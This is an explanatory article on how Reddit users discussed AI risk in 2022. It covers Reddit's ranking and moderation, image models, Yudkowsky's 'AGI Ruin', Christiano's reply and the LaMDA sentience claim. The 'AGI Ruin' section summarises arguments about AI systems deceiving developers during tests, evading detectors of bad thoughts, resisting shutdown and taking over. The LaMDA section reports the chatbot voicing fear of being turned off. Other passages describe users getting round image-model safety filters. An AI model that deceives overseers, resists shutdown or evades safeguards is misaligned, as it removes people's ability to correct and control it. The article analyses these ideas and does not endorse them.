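# AI-risk discussion on Reddit in 2022: image models, LaMDA, "AGI Ruin" and ChatGPT

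## Where on Reddit was AI risk discussed in 2022, and what record survives?

Reddit is a website where users post links, pictures and text, comment on one another's posts, and vote on posts and comments. Some users had argued about the dangers of artificial intelligence for years, and five events in 2022 gave them more to argue about. In April the company OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In June Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI since the 2000s, published the essay "AGI Ruin", and Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient (able to have feelings or experiences). Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone could download and change, came out in August. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers questions in ordinary prose. Both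 LaMDA and ChatGPT are built on language models, which are systems trained to predict text.

### What "AI risk" meant

Some users who wrote about AI risk meant the risk of human extinction. Their argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Nobody knows how to give such a system human values, so it may pursue other goals. Gaining resources and staying switched on would help it achieve those goals, whatever they are, and people could die as a side effect. The problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend is called alignment, or the control problem in older writing. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. AI timelines are estimates of how soon AGI will arrive. They matter because someone who expects AGI within ten years and someone who expects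 it in a hundred can agree on the rest of the argument and still disagree about what to do now.

Others meant harm that doesn't require AGI, such as surveillance of dissidents, automated weapons or biased loan decisions. Still others meant lost work, for instance among illustrators whose clients could now type a description and get a picture.

People who hold one of these worries are often impatient with the others. In a 2023 thread on r/SneerClub, a community that mocks believers in the extinction argument, one commenter answered a question about AI risk by asking which risk was meant. The commenter contrasted arrests, weapons and faulty factory software with a data centre that becomes superintelligent within hours and kills everyone. Further down, people complained that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from jobs and automation. A thread full of alarm about AI is therefore poor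 evidence of belief in existential risk until one has checked which risk the commenters meant.

### How Reddit decides what people see

Every post goes into a subreddit, a topic community with a name of the form r/name. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit, write its rules and can remove content that breaks them. A post's or comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) lists the ways readers can sort a subreddit's posts: "new" puts the latest first, "top" ranks by votes over a chosen period, "rising" shows posts gaining votes quickly, "controversial" shows posts with many votes on both sides, and "hot" combines votes with recency.

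The code that Reddit used to publish contains the exact rule for "hot":

hot = sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + t / 45,000

Here s is the score and t is the number of seconds between a fixed moment in December 2005 and the time of posting. Ten times the score offsets 12.5 hours of age. For example, a post from 8:00 in the morning with a score of 1,000 ties with a post from 8:30 that evening with a score of 100. The logarithm of the score is 3 for the first post and 2 for the second, but the second post's other term is 1 higher because it went up 45,000 seconds later. A post that is 50 hours old needs a score of 10,000 to tie with a brand-new post that has a score of 1.

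Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, calculated that if a post has value only the first time a reader sees it, this rule best suits people who load the site about every five and a half hours. He also found that the formula is biased towards posts that attract many votes, even when many are downvotes, because it uses the difference between upvotes and downvotes and ignores their proportion. A post with 5,000 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes ranks level with one of the same age that has 1,000 upvotes and no downvotes.

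Reddit last updated its public code on 17 October 2017, so people outside the company don't know whether any of this still held in 2022. Linux Magazine's *Reddit Closing Doors to Open Source* reports that Reddit closed the repository partly because outsiders could read its plans in the code.

Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, a feed that collects busy posts from nearly the whole site, every two minutes from 23 March 2022 to 8 February 2023, a period that covers all five events. They then tracked a random sample of 10,000 posts. Doubling the votes a post had received in the past ten minutes was associated with 161% higher odds that it would still be in the top 50 at the next reading. Doubling its total comments was associated with 92% higher odds, and doubling its age with 39% lower odds. The average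 post stayed in the top 100 for about six hours. Their statistical models leave most of the variation unexplained, and one result is odd (other things equal, a higher score was associated with a faster exit), so these figures can't replace the missing formula. They are, however, consistent with the old formula on age and recent activity.

All this suits news better than long argument. A launch announcement or a striking picture takes seconds to judge, but a long essay on alignment may drop out of sight before a reader has finished writing a reply. In Chan and colleagues' sample, 49% of posts were images and 12% were text. The median reading came from a subreddit with about 3.4 million subscribers, which leaves little room on that feed for a small specialist forum.

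Luck also affects a post's score. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen Reddit posts received an artificial upvote. With the top 1% of scores excluded, those posts finished significantly higher than untouched ones, which the paper attributes mostly to the extra visibility an early vote gives. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015), however, estimated the score each link would have earned if equal numbers of people had seen it, and found that popularity tracked this estimate more closely than earlier experiments suggested. But "quality" in that paper means the taste of whoever votes in a given subreddit. High scores on r/SneerClub and r/ControlProblem may reflect opposite opinions, and neither measures what Reddit users in general thought.

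Moderation adds a second filter, and its strength varies widely. Reddit staff and moderators together removed roughly 4% of everything users shared in 2022, according to *Reddit banned record number of posts, accounts, featuring harmful content in 2022* (Zafar, 2023). In 2020, staff removed 2% of content, and moderators and their automated tools removed 4%, according to Axios' *Reddit removed 6% of content on its platform in 2020* (2021). Single subreddits can be far stricter. In the data collected for *Anger Breeds Controversy* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), removed comments made up 5.8% of the total on r/AskReddit, 10.8% on r/technology and 42.5% on r/science.

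### The communities

In its 2022 recap, Reddit reported more than 100,000 active subreddits, 430 million posts, over 2.5 billion comments and 24 billion upvotes (Morris, 2022, *Reddit's year-in-review reveals most popular subreddits*). The comment and upvote totals run only to 20 November (Knight, 2022, *Reddit's recap celebrates the most popular posts of 2022*), ten days before ChatGPT's release. Knight's list of the year's most upvoted posts includes a picture of a giant communal drawing, a reminder that Ukraine once handed its nuclear weapons to Russia, and a cartoon squirrel finally getting his acorn.

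The forums that specialised in AI risk were far smaller. r/ControlProblem, which is about alignment and extinction, still had fewer than 22,000 subscribers around the end of 2024. Its moderators at that time told newcomers to the subject to read at least one introduction before posting, and discouraged posts that claimed to have solved the problem or dismissed it as a non-issue. The 2022 rules may have differed in detail. Such rules partly explain the agreement there that the danger was real.

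r/slatestarcodex is the unofficial forum for readers of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. His blogs and the website LessWrong are the main meeting places of the rationalist community, where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Users of r/slatestarcodex could mostly take the vocabulary of alignment and timelines for granted.

r/TheMotte grew out of that subreddit's weekly thread on political controversy, and its founding text, r/TheMotte's *What is this place?*, invites people to test their ideas on others who do not share their biases. It left Reddit in September 2022. Alexander, in *Open Thread 244*, gives worries about censorship as the reason, and one member, writing in *The Motte and the future*, was relieved to have escaped a possible shutdown but reported that people were worried about where new members would come from. By the *Culture War Roundup for the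 week of October 10, 2022* (2022) the group was holding its main discussion on its own site. Its members could thus argue about "AGI Ruin" and LaMDA on Reddit, but anything they said as a group about ChatGPT is elsewhere.

r/SneerClub existed to make fun of the rationalist community, AI fears included. Its moderators had little use for debate either. They locked the 2023 thread described above on the ground that it had turned into one, and a user who had defended the extinction argument there reported a ban for disagreeing.

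Technical readers had r/MachineLearning, for research and professional talk, and r/mlscaling, a narrower forum about the effects of training larger models on more data. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison noted a typical r/MachineLearning thread, which asked for the best current explanation of why deep learning, the method behind all the systems named here, works at all. Willison was struck by how little the researchers agreed. The question bears on risk because it is hard to show that a method is safe when nobody can explain why it works, but a search for "AI risk" would miss the thread.

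r/Futurology and r/singularity drew a more general public. The former covers news about future technology of every sort. The latter takes its name from the singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving AI changes the world faster than anyone can predict, and many of its users look forward to it. Risk also came up in communities that had formed around a product or a trade, among them r/dalle2, r/StableDiffusion, r/ChatGPT and the art subreddits.

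It is mostly impossible to rank these places by their size in 2022. A dated figure exists for a neighbouring subreddit, r/EffectiveAltruism, which belongs to a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its causes. It had 22,000 subscribers on 1 January 2023, the figure used to resolve Metaculus' forecasting question *How many subscribers will the Effective Altruism subreddit have* (2022). *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* reports that Reddit has since announced that subreddits will display weekly visitors instead of subscriber counts, so current pages won't help estimate the old sizes.

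### What a reader can still check

Much of the 2022 discussion is probably still on Reddit's servers, but it is harder to find than it was. Willison records that around 25 June 2024 Reddit changed the file that sets which pages automated crawlers may fetch, and the file now bars them all. Google, which pays to license Reddit's content, seems to receive a different version and became the only search engine that still worked properly on the site. In August 2025 Reddit said it would also block the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages. The Archive may still record Reddit's homepage, but not posts, comments or profiles. Reddit said it was doing this because AI companies had been taking its data from those copies. The block does not erase older copies, but the Wayback Machine can no longer save any 2022 thread that nobody had saved by then.

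Threads that can still be opened have often changed since 2022. Users delete comments and moderators remove them, sometimes leaving replies to missing comments. Scores keep changing after a discussion ends, so a comment's score today does not show what it was in June 2022. Vote counts were inexact even at the time, because Reddit altered the displayed numbers to confuse spammers. Stoddard had to correct his data for this practice, called "vote fuzzing".

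Copies outside Reddit fix some of this but introduce other biases. The r/SneerClub archive is rare in preserving whole conversations in which ordinary users talk freely about AI risk. But nearly all of these conversations start from contempt for the idea, and the moderators had banned some of the users who defended it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, saves copies of pages he links to at gwern.net. He chooses pages according to his interests, which lie close to the rationalist community and to scaling research. A saved page may also lack its discussion. For example, the copy of r/TheMotte's founding text has the rules but no comments. Threads that bloggers and journalists quoted are easier to find, but people tend to quote what was funny, extreme or, in hindsight, right.

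Research datasets come closest to a neutral record. Pushshift, an independent project, collected Reddit posts and comments going back to 2005, and most academic work on the site used it. Chan and colleagues call it defunct, though large copies still circulate. *Self-host Reddit* describes software for searching a copy of 2.38 billion posts offline. Such a copy lets a researcher count the mentions of "alignment" in a subreddit, which a collection of links does not. The record is still incomplete, because moderators or their bots removed some comments before Pushshift could save them. The bulk archive described by Archive Team, a volunteer preservation group, also leaves out images and videos hosted by Reddit, which matters for 2022 because so many arguments that year began with a generated image.

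Published studies narrow the data further. Chen and colleagues started from the 100 subreddits with the most subscribers and dropped discussions with fewer than five comments. This is sensible for a study of anger, but it excludes forums as small as r/ControlProblem.

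## What did DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion change in the discussion?

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both generated images from text, but their makers released them on different terms. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022. Its images were 1,024 pixels on a side, up from 256 in the 2021 version, and users could replace part of an existing picture, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. The model ran on OpenAI's computers, and users had to join a waiting list and accept a content policy that restricted violent, hateful and sexual images. Willison (2022), in *First impressions of DALL-E, generating images from text*, reported that he got access only in June and discovered the limit of 50 images a day when he reached it.

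The start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August with researchers from LMU Munich and the company Runway, according to its *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion*. The model had open weights, meaning its trained parameters were public. CDM, a music technology site, reported that running it required a graphics card with about 6.9 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers had. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) describes how version 2.0, released in November, restricted pictures of celebrities, nudity and imitations of artists' styles. But people who had downloaded the earlier version could keep using it.

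### From good pictures to AI timelines

In April a user of r/slatestarcodex compiled a long list of DALL-E 2 samples. The first part covered every prompt (the user's typed description) whose results Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was posting at the time, and the last part collected pictures that people had found interesting. Separating the two was useful because product announcements normally show only the best results, although the first part may also have been selective if Altman chose which requests to answer. Several prompts were about AI itself, including one for a humanoid AGI passing the Turing test.

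People had long thought art would be hard for computers, but a model learned to make convincing pictures, mainly from a great deal of data and computing power. The serious version of the inference is roughly that other abilities that seem hard may be learned the same way, and sooner than most people expect.

The argument is weakest where it moves from image generation to general ability. DALL-E 2 could not plan or act in the world, so its pictures are evidence about AGI only insofar as they show how far scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) can go. How much they should shorten someone's AGI timelines depends on what that person already expected. One commenter outside Reddit thought the image quality should not surprise people who followed the field, but wondered whether it would finally persuade the public that AGI was coming. Another suspected that companies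 timed their announcements around conferences, which left readers too alarmed for a week or so and not alarmed enough a month later.

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from DALL-E 2's mistakes. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a LessWrong post by a user who had spent days testing it, praised its images of stock-photo subjects but found it poor at anime, written text and scenes with several characters. In the comments, a prompt for a horizontal row of five squares produced the wrong number. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, one of Scott Alexander's blogs, noticed that the model tended to apply all the adjectives in a prompt to all the nouns, and perhaps did not distinguish "looking through" a telescope from being near one. It also handled negation badly. *Playing with DALL·E 2* reported that moving the word "surrealistic" within a prompt produced quite different puppies, and that asking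 for a poker game produced distorted people.

People usually replied that such failures would fade with scale. A commenter under the LessWrong post argued that image models were nowhere near the point where more computing power stops helping, and that developers could use ten times as much without wasting it. Google soon announced Imagen, a model with a much larger component for reading the prompt, and reported better results on counting, spatial relations and written text. The commenter took this as strong support, and it was, although the public could not yet try Imagen and had to rely on Google's samples. If more scale lets a model draw the right number of squares, then miscounting them was a bad reason to think the method had reached its limit. That is a much narrower claim than that AGI is near, and it leaves open whether the method leads to general intelligence.

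A thread on r/AnimeResearch, a small technical subreddit about generating and analysing anime, shows why these failures were hard to interpret. DALL-E 2 drew anime surprisingly badly. Gwern Branwen, who posts as gwern, reported that prompts for Asuka, a red-haired pilot from the series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, produced Western-looking illustrations of her in football shirts or something like a *Star Trek* uniform. Prompts that included the word "manga" produced photographs of books with a red-haired girl on the cover.

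He guessed that OpenAI had removed nearly all anime from the training data. What remained would be mostly Western fan art, in which Asuka often wears a German football kit because fans draw her that way during World Cups. After OpenAI described its data preparation, he suggested how this could have happened. A filter for sexual images might have learned to reject anime in general after being trained on a few sexual examples. A later step removed near-duplicates, and if the system that compared images was poor at telling anime drawings apart, it could have discarded many different ones as copies.

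Stable Diffusion, which came later, was smaller, cheaper and worse overall than DALL-E 2, but much better at anime. This is good evidence that DALL-E 2's problem with anime lay in its data, though it doesn't establish which filtering step was responsible. Users also noticed better anime from DALL-E 2 around the start of May, which suggests that OpenAI had quietly changed something. The early Asuka pictures partly reflected the company's filters, so they were not a reliable measure of what the method could do.

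Members of r/dalle2, the subreddit for the model's users, ran an "imitation game", a reference to Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. The *'DALL·E 2' directory* on Branwen's website preserves the title and address of the results thread, but not the results. The Decoder reported figures from a different test, on a separate website, where more than 40,000 visitors tried to tell DALL-E 2's images from human-made ones in the test's first week. They averaged 18 correct answers out of 30, where guessing would give 15. Of those who saw a DALL-E 2 picture of fried chicken, 82% took it for a real photograph. A model can make a convincing picture of fried chicken and still fail to draw five squares, so such a score depends heavily on which pictures the organisers choose.

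### Misuse and the case against open release

Users on r/AnimeResearch mostly saw safety filtering as a defect. One asked how long it would take someone to make an open, uncensored equivalent for anime. Branwen answered that it could take almost arbitrarily long, because far more people want to enjoy such a model than to build one. He was waiting for a large open model, trained on general images, that others could adapt, and Stable Diffusion soon provided one.

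The most developed argument that this was dangerous appeared not on Reddit but on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In a post from autumn 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew granted that OpenAI's precautions had worked on DALL-E 2 itself, citing anecdotes on Reddit from users who had tried to generate pornography with phrases such as "transparent swimsuit" and had often been banned instead. But they argued that by publishing a paper about its method, OpenAI had shown competitors that such a model was possible and given them many of the details.

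Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration for Stable Diffusion. It planned to give the model's weights to approved applicants, but someone leaked them online a few days early. The filter that came with the model worked poorly, and users could switch it off. With only three to five photographs of a person, they could also train the model further to depict that person, including in sexual images made without consent. All this happened less than five months after the DALL-E 2 paper. Within days of the release, Reddit had banned three subreddits devoted to sexual images made with the model, citing its rule against non-consensual intimate media.

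Casper and colleagues thought the pattern would matter more with stronger systems. If competitors can copy a guarded model within months, a careful company's lead does little for safety, and racing to be first makes things worse. A commenter applied this to AGI, concluding that existential risk depends on the least careful developer who has a copy.

Other commenters on the EA Forum were unconvinced. One said that a critic in the 1910s could have condemned film in the same way, as mere entertainment that propagandists would exploit. Another compared image models to cameras, which governments do not restrict even though people use them to commit sex crimes. A third preferred laws against making deepfake pornography to limits on the technology, since Photoshop could already produce it. There was also the familiar objection that if OpenAI held back, someone else would go ahead.

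The original post gave no estimate of the additional harm, as one of these critics complained. In reply, one of its authors cited a count of about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019. That count is evidence that the problem existed, but it predates both models, so it can't show how much they added to it. The comparison with cameras is also incomplete, because Stable Diffusion doesn't require the victim to be present. It needs a few pictures, which the victim may have posted for friends.

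The claim about copying is harder to judge. The authors believed that images of this kind were probably inevitable, but that OpenAI had made them arrive sooner. The r/AnimeResearch thread gives some reason to think the effect was small. When DALL-E 2 was new, a user there was already experimenting with latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, and found its output less impressive but good in its own right. So at least part of the work was under way before anyone could copy DALL-E 2. But Branwen later estimated that only one to three people in the world trained open anime models from scratch, and thought those models would still be bad if a hacker had not stolen and leaked one from the company NovelAI. If so few people can build these systems, the original developers' decisions may matter a good deal.

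The theft also set off a quarrel about who controlled the Stable Diffusion community. In October 2022 users of r/StableDiffusion, the model's main subreddit, disputed who should moderate it. A readable thread from that dispute is hard to find, but imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque* records a related one on Discord, a chat service. Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, had approved a ban on the developer of a popular interface for the model, saying the company would not support stolen code. He also said that it would be unhealthy for Stability AI to be at the centre of everything, and that people could build communities elsewhere. He thought the model should be allowed to produce anything legal, and noted that users could always train missing material back in.

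### Artists and the suspicion of AI

Artists' immediate questions were whether an AI-generated picture counted as someone's work and whether it belonged in their subreddit. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed fifteen subreddit moderators about how they were adapting to AI-generated content. Some moderators were willing to lose newcomers to protect what their community valued. By the end of 2022, r/Dune, r/Illustration and r/DigitalArt had banned AI art, and so had r/Art, according to Vice's *I Don't Believe You*.

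That December r/Art's moderators removed "A Muse in Warzone", an illustration by Ben Moran, a digital artist in Vietnam, and banned Moran for posting AI art. Moran said the picture was made in Photoshop and offered to show the process. Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art* reported that a moderator did not believe this and told Moran to "find a different style". Landymore's *Artist Says They Were Banned Because Their Art Looked Like AI* quoted the reason: "No one is going to believe when you say it's not AI." After Moran described the ban on Twitter on 27 December, the argument spread so widely that r/Art, with about 22 million members, went into lockdown.

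A rule against AI art is difficult to enforce by eye. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people misclassified 38.7% of images and the best automatic detector misclassified 13%. Even that detector would be unreliable where AI images are rare. If 10 pictures in 1,000 came from AI and the detector erred 13% of the time on both kinds, it would catch about 9 of the AI pictures and wrongly flag about 129 of the others, so more than nine in ten accusations would be false.

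Matatov and colleagues relied on what users wrote to find AI images, rather than inspecting the images. They searched image and video posts from 57 art subreddits, up to the end of 2023, for 68 terms related to AI. A language model then judged whether the matching text implied that the attached picture came from AI. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own in 82% to 93% of cases, depending on the type of text. They found 5,998 posts in which the poster disclosed the use of AI and 4,375 in which somebody else suggested it, with some overlap.

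Together these made up 0.49% of image posts in 2022 and 2023. The share was the same in the 24 subreddits that banned AI images and the 33 whose rules did not mention them. The true share of AI images could be much higher, since the method misses any that nobody remarked on. Some of the accusations were presumably false, like the one against Moran.

Disclosed AI posts rose from early 2022, peaked in August and then declined. Accusations of AI use rose around August and stayed high for longer. Part of the early rise in disclosed posts came from a single account that had made 602 of them by early May, but the two trends still differ without it. The decline may mean that the novelty wore off, or that posters learned not to admit using AI. The data can't separate these explanations, and the second would make suspicion more reasonable.

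AI also brought in new people. In subreddits with an AI ban, newcomers made about a quarter of the disclosed AI posts, compared with under 7% of image posts in general. Only 8.6% of newcomers to these subreddits whose first post was an AI picture posted there again after a month or more, compared with 23.5% of all newcomers. In subreddits with no rule on AI, the two rates were close, at 17.8% and 18.7%. The subreddit categories are based on the rules in force when the data were collected, so some bans probably began partway through the period.

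Hostility grew most in subreddits with no rule on AI art. Between early and late 2023, the share of accusing comments with a negative tone rose from 28% to 51% there, compared with 39% to 42% in subreddits that banned it. So a subreddit without a ban was not necessarily friendly to people posting AI art.

### How much of this was about existential risk?

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, collected 122,506 conversations about AI from 80 creative subreddits between April 2022 and February 2025. The subreddits include traditional art forums and communities for particular tools, such as r/StableDiffusion. The researchers read 900 conversations closely, 810 of which were about AI, and used a language model to classify the rest with 81% accuracy.

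Of the 810, 46.0% were about getting tools to work and 11.5% about ethics and responsible use. Monthly conversations about using tools rose from 39 in April 2022 to over 900 in November. Those about ethics rose from 13 to 67 over the same period, then to 276 in December, when ChatGPT was new and the app Lensa was selling AI portraits. Image models led to more argument about ethics, but requests for help grew much faster. The published figures imply that ethics fell from about 18% of conversations in April, when there were only about 72, to 4.3% by October.

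Liu and colleagues sorted the 93 ethics conversations they read into seven groups. The largest, with 36, was about effects on jobs, creative work and education. Another 17 were about misuse and safety, including complaints that safety measures spoiled the output and attempts to get around those measures. The other groups were bias, copyright, comparisons between AI and people, data privacy and company policy. No group was about extinction or loss of control. The broader groups may include a few remarks on those subjects, and creative subreddits are not the first place to look for people worried about extinction. But the r/AnimeResearch thread, whose participants took scaling very seriously, contains nothing about extinction either. The clearest argument connecting these image models to existential risk was the one on the EA Forum.

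## How did Reddit respond in June to "AGI Ruin" and the LaMDA sentience claim?

Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin", published on 5 June 2022, was entirely about extinction, which had hardly come up in the arguments over image models. Six days later the Washington Post reported Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, which led people to ask what a chatbot could feel and what it could talk people into.

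### Why Yudkowsky expected AGI to kill everyone

Yudkowsky had already announced his pessimism on April Fools' Day, when he posted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment group he co-founded, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". Although the title was a joke, he seriously thought it was obvious by then that humanity would not solve alignment. He suggested that people work to improve the odds anyway and count each improvement as dignity.

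He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts the same. Going from a 1 in 1,000 chance to 2 in 1,000 adds about as much dignity as going from 50% to 67%. Even someone who expects to lose therefore has a reason to keep working. He also told readers not to lie, panic or gamble on desperate schemes.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) set out his reasons in 43 numbered points. The first nine explain why nobody can avoid the problem, the next 27 why known methods don't solve it, and the last seven why he had little hope for the people working on it. He set a low bar for success and would accept an AGI that did the necessary work with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence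 in six months.

Yudkowsky's central argument starts from the claim that alignment must work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everybody. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure here. He argued that holding back would only delay the danger, because the necessary chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected five more groups to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first.

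The leading group would therefore have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop all the others. His example was destroying every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He said he wasn't recommending this, only showing how much power such an act would take. He thought any system weak enough to be safe by default would be too weak to carry one out.

The next difficulty is that developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it, which they can't do if an output kills them. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. But a weak system has no realistic chance of overthrowing its developers, so tests can't show what it would do if it had one. A more capable system might behave well during tests to deceive its developers.

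Training a system towards a goal also does not necessarily give it that goal. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. He added that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training case and goes wrong elsewhere. He concluded that a system's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment.

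Finally, developers can't check a model's goal by looking inside it, because nobody could tell from its huge tables of numbers whether it was planning to kill people. Training a model to satisfy a detector of bad thoughts would produce some better thoughts and some bad ones that the detector missed. Catching one system in a plot would not tell developers how to build a stronger system that didn't plot.

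These steps depend on one another. For example, if developers could read a system's goals reliably, they would face much less uncertainty on the first critical try. The evidence for the step about goals is also thin. Yudkowsky called human evolution the "one data point" in which a process of this kind produced general intelligence. One case shows that the goal can get lost, but not how often that happens or whether developers could prevent it.

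Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote the main reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", on LessWrong on 19 June. He agreed that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, that dangerous systems might arrive soon and without an agreed warning sign, and that many alignment projects avoided the central difficulties.

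But Christiano thought Yudkowsky conflated two claims. In Christiano's view, even if people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, they could still learn a great deal from earlier failures. He expected AI to improve gradually enough that weaker systems would speed up research, including alignment research, before any system could wipe people out with advanced technology. He also found animal breeding a better comparison than evolution, since developers can shape training on purpose. He thought humans bred for friendliness might well have turned out friendly.

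The disagreement turns largely on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. If they do, developers can practise on the weak ones, but the gradual progress Christiano expects helps much less if the worst failures appear only once a system can defeat humanity. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judged Christiano's forecasts to have been better than Yudkowsky's, but not by much. Christiano was never an optimist in the usual sense. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

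How Reddit users responded to "AGI Ruin" is mostly unknown. Searches of r/slatestarcodex and r/SneerClub found no thread about the essay, but old threads are hard to find, and the searches did not cover r/ControlProblem or r/singularity, either of which may well have had one. So it would be wrong to conclude that Reddit ignored the essay, or to guess Reddit's reaction from LessWrong's.

The April post, "Death with Dignity", came up in an r/SneerClub thread about LaMDA, *Less skeptical of claims that the AI will convince people*. One user asked whether Yudkowsky shouldn't be doing something dramatic with humanity's remaining hours, and someone replied by pasting in the post's summary.

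### What Lemoine claimed

In *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, Tiku (2022) reported that Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test it for discriminatory language and hate speech. When the conversation turned to religion, he noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood, and pressed further. LaMDA told him that it had a deep fear of being turned off, which it said would be exactly like death.

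Lemoine was also impressed by an exchange about whether a robot that must obey people is a slave. LaMDA asked how a butler differs from a slave, and Lemoine replied that a butler gets paid. LaMDA answered that it didn't need money because it was an AI, and Lemoine took this as a sign that it understood its own needs.

Lemoine's evidence was what LaMDA said about itself. He told Tiku that he had concluded, in his capacity as a priest, that it was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. He was more cautious in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the document he shared with Google executives in April. He and a collaborator wrote that they could not yet answer the question definitively, but that people should take it seriously.

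Google's spokesman said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found no evidence for it and "lots of evidence against it". He said that systems like LaMDA imitate the kinds of exchanges found in millions of sentences. The company put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, after he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee.

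Outside experts mostly sided with Google. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who dismissed the claim, had just written in the Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent.

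### The argument on r/SneerClub

Users of r/SneerClub mostly came to laugh at Lemoine, but they also made a fairly complete case against his evidence, and one user kept arguing back.

Commenters objected first to how Lemoine had questioned LaMDA. When Tiku asked it whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. When she phrased her questions as he advised, the conversation became fluent. One commenter pointed out that Lemoine had failed to apply the same explanation to his own conversations with LaMDA. Another thought he should have tried to break the system, as people did with ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled users until they asked harder questions.

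Tiku's two attempts are the closest thing in the story to an experiment, though a tiny one. They suggest that LaMDA's description of itself depended on how people addressed it, so its "yes" and its "no" are equally weak evidence about whether it was sentient.

Users then ran into this problem themselves when they tried to interpret a strange sentence in the transcript, which described a fear of being turned off "to help me focus on helping others". Some found it meaningless, since being turned off helps nobody focus. One took it to mean that fear of death inspires good deeds. Another read it as a worry that LaMDA would be turned off if it wasn't useful, and after thinking about it for a couple of days decided that this was probably what the AI had meant. Someone replied that the word "meant" already assumed an intention behind the sentence, and the user accepted the point. People also interpret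 each other's awkward sentences generously, but they have independent reason to think that another person meant something.

The transcript had also been edited. One user compared Lemoine's method to photographing clouds, keeping only the pictures that look like dogs, and concluding that clouds are dogs. The user who defended the possibility of sentience answered that editing only made the conversation more impressive, and that a person who talks incoherently most of the time is still conscious.

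Both had a point. Lemoine relied on how well LaMDA talked, so leaving out bad passages would damage his case, but LaMDA could talk badly and still feel something. It is less clear that he left any out. In the version of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* published on 15 June, Lemoine (2022) said that he and his collaborator had joined several chat sessions together and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's responses. He did not say there whether they had dropped any exchanges, so the commenters who said he had removed bad answers were claiming more than his note shows.

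The most technical objection was that a chatbot like LaMDA keeps nothing from earlier conversations. At each turn, it receives the conversation so far and produces a continuation. The numbers it learned in training stay the same, and it can take in only a limited amount of text. One user cited 175 billion numbers and a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), but those figures belong to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. LaMDA was a similar but separate system, and *LaMDA Comes Alive?* describes how it could also run searches before answering.

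The point still holds despite this difference, because a search might supply facts about the world but not memories of time with relatives. LaMDA's statement that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family described something it had never done. The user predicted that if someone had asked LaMDA about its mother, it would have made one up.

This is a good reason to distrust what LaMDA said about its life, but a much weaker reason to deny that it felt anything. The same user compared any human kind of consciousness LaMDA might have to that of someone with severe amnesia, but people with severe amnesia can still be in pain.

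Others asked what "turned off" could mean to a program that does nothing between prompts. One doubted that it could dread death as animals do, since their dread comes from billions of years of evolution for survival. Another said they wouldn't like somebody else to control their off switch either. A system could also resist shutdown without fear, because it can't finish its task once it is off. As Yudkowsky put it in *AGI Ruin*, it can't bring the coffee if it is dead. What LaMDA said about being turned off is poor evidence of that kind of planning too, because, as one user noted, LaMDA talked just as an AI in a story would. That is unsurprising in a system trained on what people write.

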